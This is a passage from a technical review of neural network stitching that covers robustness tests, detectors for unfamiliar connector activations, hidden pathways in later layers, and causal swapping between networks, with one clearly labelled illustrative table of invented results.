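On the fMoW satellite images, the general connectors scored 0.9 and 0.8 points below the specialised ones. These gaps amount to about 14 and 13 of the 1,612 test images, which is within sampling error. On the moths and butterflies from iNaturalist, the general connectors did equally well in one direction and 2.2 points better in the other. Mai and colleagues suggest that the general images resemble iNaturalist more than fMoW, so the connector could benefit from a collection about 50 times the size of the iNaturalist training set.

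They conclude that stitching captures a fundamental alignment between the two models rather than a narrow mapping for one task. The results do rule out a shortcut that the connector learned from the satellite images. But the new linear classifier was trained on satellite images, so it can succeed whenever the stitched features keep the land-use classes separable, even if those features differ greatly from SigLIP2's own. The late cut makes this easier, since only two of the receiver's layers follow the connector.

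A stricter test would train the classifier on SigLIP2's unstitched features, freeze it, and attach it to the stitched network. If the general connector translates DINOv2's features properly, the frozen classifier should still work, and its predictions should match those it makes for SigLIP2 alone. A connector that only preserves class information would probably fail, because the classifier could no longer adapt to it.

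### Corrupted and shifted images

Blur, noise and poor lighting are more common in practice than deliberate attacks, but there appears to be no published standard corruption test of stitched networks. The closest case is *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024), which recombines pretrained ImageNet networks. It fits the connectors on 16,384 ImageNet training images. To choose between networks, it validates them on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original test images, and it runs the final test on ImageNet's own validation set. Validation therefore involves a mild change of data, but the paper does not compare how the parents and the stitched network respond to it.

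A corruption test would need little extra work, since the connector stays fixed and only the test images change. Here are invented results for two stitched networks that share a receiver:

| | Sender, clean → blurred | Receiver, clean → blurred | Stitched network, clean → blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 94% → 60% | 95% → 85% | 93% → 61% |
| Pair B | 94% → 84% | 95% → 85% | 93% → 55% |

Both stitched networks lose more than 30 points, but only in pair B is there reason to suspect the connector. In pair A, the sender does poorly on blurred images even on its own. In pair B, the parents' accuracies on blurred images add up to 169%, so both are right on at least 69% of them. The stitched network is right on only 55%, so on at least 14% of the images it is wrong and both parents are right.

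Those are the images to examine, and the self-stitches should be tested on them too. Fitting on clean images can make any connector sensitive to blur, even one between identical networks. If the self-stitches fail on the same images, the representations in pair B may still be compatible, and including some blurred images when fitting the connector may be enough to fix the problem.

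## Checking the activations the connector produces

All the tests so far compare outputs. A more direct check is to compare the activations the connector produces at the joining layer with those the receiver normally has there.

The connector's activations can differ greatly from the receiving model's own without changing the predicted label, because many activation patterns make the model output "cat", and no photograph would produce most of them. A connector trained on labels can use any of these patterns.

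### The hacking hypothesis

Hernandez and colleagues found that late sender layers work well in front of much earlier receiver layers. To explain this, they suspected that the connector might produce something like an "average" member of each class, or an adversarial pattern. They called this the hacking hypothesis.

To test this, they fitted two connectors for each pair of layers, one by training on the labels and one by direct matching. They then measured the mean squared error between each connector's output and the receiver's own activations. If the label-trained connector was hacking the receiver, they expected its error to be many orders of magnitude larger than the directly matched connector's.

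The result was inconclusive. In one of the four reported sets of averages over all pairs of layers, the label-trained connector's error was about 1,000 times that of the directly matched one, but in the other three it was only about two to three times as large. Some of these averages are also hard to interpret because a few enormous errors dominate them. In one set, the smallest error was about 0.0002 and the mean was about 260,000.

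The comparison also had a weak baseline, because direct matching minimises the error being compared, so a smaller error was to be expected. There is no agreed size at which a gap becomes evidence of hacking. The directly matched connectors also failed to give high accuracy, even though they were trained for 30 passes through the data and the label-trained ones for only four. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, without labels, the connector had no information about which directions mattered. They also connected intermediate layers to a receiver's first layer, so that the connector's output was an image they could look at. The images had less detail when the sender's layer was deeper, but showed no other clear pattern.

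### A detector for unfamiliar activations

Balogh and Jelasity replaced raw distance with a detector trained to recognise what is normal for a particular layer. They built one for each joining layer of each receiver, in two stages:

1. They trained a classifier to predict an image's class from the receiver's activations at that layer.
2. They trained it further to separate activations that come from ordinary images from those that come from a set of 300,000 unrelated images.

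The separation uses a score called energy. If $z_c(a)$ is the detector's logit for class $c$ given the activations $a$, then

$$E(a) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c(a)}.$$

Energy is low when the detector produces a high logit for at least one class. With ten classes, one logit of 12 and nine of 0 give an energy of about −12, while ten logits of 0 give about −2.3. The second training stage pushed the energy of ordinary activations below −25 and that of unrelated activations above −7.

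Balogh and Jelasity then compared the connector's output with the receiver's own activations on CIFAR-10 test images, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connector activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen receiver activation. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, and at 1 it separates the two sets completely.

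Connectors fitted on labels mostly produced unfamiliar activations, which in most cases were completely separable from normal ones. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Most label-fitted stitches nevertheless had excellent relative accuracy. Direct matching, by contrast, produced activations that looked abnormal only when the stitched network's accuracy was low.

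This is much better evidence for hacking than the mean squared errors. The detectors' training data included no connector outputs, so the detectors had not learned to recognize connectors. Resizing could also have made the activations unfamiliar, because the connector has to stretch or shrink the activation grid when it joins distant layers of a ResNet. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built a ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size, and label-trained connectors between distant layers still produced unfamiliar activations.

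Some layers also received unfamiliar activations when stitched to themselves, even though the connector started as the identity map. That map is already a perfect connector between identical representations, so training on labels must have moved the connector away from producing the receiver's normal activations. A high AUROC is therefore evidence about the fitted connector and does not establish that the two representations are incompatible.

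AUROC also measures how consistent a difference is, not how large. Suppose the receiver's own activations have energies between −30 and −26, and the connector's between −25.5 and −24. The AUROC is 1, although the shift is small and may not affect the output.

A low AUROC does not show that the connector's activations belong to the right images, because the detector does not check this. For example, Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself with shifted labels. If the connector turned the activations for a handwritten 7 into those of an ordinary 8, the detector would find nothing unusual. The distance to the receiver's own activations for the same image would show the change. Clustered random noise has no corresponding image, so there is no distance to measure, but a detector can still test whether the connector's output looks normal.

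### Which layer looks most similar

Unfamiliar activations may explain why label-trained connectors often failed to identify a layer as most similar to itself. Balogh and Jelasity also ran the test between two networks that differ only in their random initialisation, where the corresponding layer should come out as most similar:

| Method and score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Tiny | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Tiny |
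|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained connector, relative accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, relative accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, activation distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The two rows for direct matching use the same connectors. Scoring them by activation distance instead of accuracy raises the success rate between ResNets from 66% to 92.5%, so the final accuracy loses some of the information that the activations contain about the layer.

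The same-network columns are the stronger test, because nothing can be more similar to a layer than the layer itself. Between two networks, the corresponding layer is only the most plausible match. All the methods do badly on the vision transformers in the comparisons between networks, possibly because neighbouring transformer blocks are nearly interchangeable.

### Rank inside the receiver

Smith and colleagues used a simpler check on their colour and digit networks. They recorded the activations after the first receiver layer behind the connector and estimated their rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For this estimate, they counted the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix that were at least a thousandth of the largest.

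All the senders tested with the same digit receiver passed the accuracy test, but the activations the connector produced differed in rank. With the connector before the second or third residual block, the rank differed clearly between the digit network's own early layers and those of a network trained on images where colour and digit always match. Clustered noise also gave a different rank from real senders. In VGG19, an older convolutional design, the noise again produced ranks unlike those of the unstitched digit network on digit images.

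Different ranks are good evidence that the receiver processes two senders' activations differently. Equal ranks are much weaker evidence that it processes them the same way, since two sets of activations can vary in the same number of directions without sharing any of them. The rank also depends on the choice of threshold, which excludes directions with little variation compared with the largest, however much the later layers depend on them.

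The digit network stitched to itself had a different rank from the unstitched network. A gap between a stitched network and its unstitched receiver may therefore come from fitting the connector alone, so the self-stitch is the fairer reference. The gap before the second and third blocks remains under this stricter comparison, because the digit sender there is the self-stitch.

### Differences the receiver ignores

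An activation that the receiver would not normally produce may have no effect on its later layers. Many networks apply a ReLU after a layer, which replaces every negative number with zero. If the receiver's own activation is −1 and the connector produces −5, both become 0, so the later layers receive the same value. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* uses this example to argue for measuring errors further along the network, after irrelevant differences like this one have disappeared.

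Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general definition. If $\psi$ is the rest of the network and $X$ is a set of activations, the behavioural null space is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

A deviation $v$ that never affects the output is considered harmless for most claims about what the later layers compute. A deviation is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but now influences the output.

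They show how this can happen in a tiny network with three ReLU units, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. They take activations from class B and add the average difference between the two classes, which is a common way to turn one class into another:

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
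| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, shifted towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, shifted towards A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted examples get the answer "A", but the first gets it entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Natural examples of A also produce these final scores, so a researcher who looked only at the output would not notice this.

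Direct matching penalises harmless and harmful deviations alike, which helps explain why it sometimes rejects layers that work well when researchers fit the connector through the output. In practice, it may not be too strict. Balogh and Jelasity removed more and more detail from a layer's activations and measured how well a linear classifier could still predict the labels. The accuracy of directly matched networks fell in much the same order as the classifier's, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across two designs and three datasets. However, a linear classifier measures how much class information is available, and a particular receiver may use that information differently.

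### Errors that grow after the joining layer

Small deviations can also be more serious than they look. Mai and colleagues compared direct matching with final feature matching and showed that two connectors can look equally faithful at the layer where the networks are joined but have very different effects in later layers. A researcher should therefore measure the distance at several later layers too.

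Mai and colleagues suggest that matching final features before training the connector on labels lowers the risk of unfamiliar activations. This may help, but it is not enough by itself, since Balogh and Jelasity's label-trained connectors started from direct matching and still drifted away from the receiver's normal activations.

The latest evidence on where to look comes from interventions in single language models rather than from stitching. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts and could be switched off. Liu and Chen then replaced activations to change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". If a successful change disappeared when the pathways were off, it had worked by the wrong mechanism.

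Distance at the point of intervention was a poor way to tell wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Two common measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to the local surface around it, separated the two groups with AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.62. Values below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually *closer* to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change often has to be larger.

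Their alternative is to intervene again further along. They record the normal range of each later neuron on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then rerun the altered model with every neuron forced to stay within its range. If $m$ is the model's margin in favour of its answer, $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin after this restriction and $m_{\text{typical}}$ is the median margin on natural inputs, the score is

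$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}.$$

For example, if the margin falls from 5 to 1 and a typical margin is 4, the score is 1. A score of 0 means the answer did not depend on any neuron leaving its normal range. A deviation that has no effect on the later layers' output therefore scores 0, however large it is.

This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. First moving the later activations towards the nearest natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases.

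The same test would be easy to run on a stitched classifier, using the receiver's later layers and grouping natural images by predicted class. Connectors probably need it, too. Liu and Chen planted easily detectable pathways in models, then used gradient descent to find an intervention. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successes went mainly through those pathways. Training a connector on labels also uses gradient descent through frozen layers, so it could exploit similar pathways. But in unmodified models, standard interventions almost never depended on out-of-range neurons, so the experiment with planted pathways does not show how common the problem is.

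In GPT-2, the smallest of the four models, penalizing unnatural activations in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on hidden pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. Functional latent alignment constrains stitching in a similar way by fitting the connector to the receiver's activations at the joining layer and later layers.

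### Swapping part of the activations

Ordinary stitching replaces the receiver's activations completely. A causal swapping test replaces only the part that is supposed to carry a particular piece of information, then checks whether the receiver's behaviour changes accordingly. *Model Alignment Search* does this between networks. It learns an invertible map for each one, essentially a rotation, that gathers the shared information into the same few coordinates. In the notation used for stitching, the new activations are

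$$\tilde g = Q_g^{-1}\Big[(I-D)\,Q_g\, g_{\leq j}(x') + D\,Q_f\, f_{\leq i}(x)\Big].$$

$Q_f$ and $Q_g$ are the two maps, and $D$ selects the shared coordinates. The sender processes the input $x$, while the receiver processes a different input $x'$ and keeps its own values outside the selected coordinates. If $D$ selected every coordinate, nothing from $x'$ would remain and the swap would be an ordinary stitch.

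Most of the experiments use small networks that count. A network sees between 1 and 20 items and must then produce the same number of responses. If the sender has seen seven items and the receiver three, the receiver should give seven responses after the swap. The method trains and tests swaps within each network and in both directions between them, and the reported accuracy is that of the worst direction.

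For two recurrent networks trained on this task, an ordinary connector was almost perfect with a rank of only 2, while swapping needed about four coordinates. *Model Alignment Search* gives two reasons. A connector can use directions that the sender doesn't use, and it needs only one adequate pattern of activations for each response, without reproducing the receiver's natural variation. A swap must work alongside the rest of the receiver's own activations, so it is harder to pass with a single fixed pattern. The result shows that swapping is more demanding, but not that stitching gave a wrong answer, since the two networks differed only in their initialisation and may well count in the same way.

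The expected result is clearer when comparing a recurrent network with a transformer. Earlier research had found that these transformers recount the items at every step instead of storing a running total, so replacing the stored activations should not transfer the count. Swapping accuracy was low, as expected, although CKA similarity was fairly high. An ordinary stitch might also have failed here, so this result is better evidence against relying on geometric similarity than against stitching.

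Swapping could also be useful for the colour sender and the digit receiver if colour and digit vary independently in the images. The researcher could show the sender a red 3 and the receiver a green 8, then check whether the receiver answers "3". A sender that had discarded shape would fail. If colour and digit always matched, the swapped coordinates could carry only the colour and still produce the expected digit. The researcher therefore needs to know which information should move and to have images in which it varies separately from everything else.

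Swaps can also create unfamiliar activations. In a geometric example from Grant and colleagues, a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around its centre. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. They also found that three common intervention methods moved the activations of real language models away from their natural distribution.

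As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the swap to land near the average of natural activations that contain the intended information. In a small synthetic test, this reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Swaps trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a successful swap still needs checking in the receiver's later layers.
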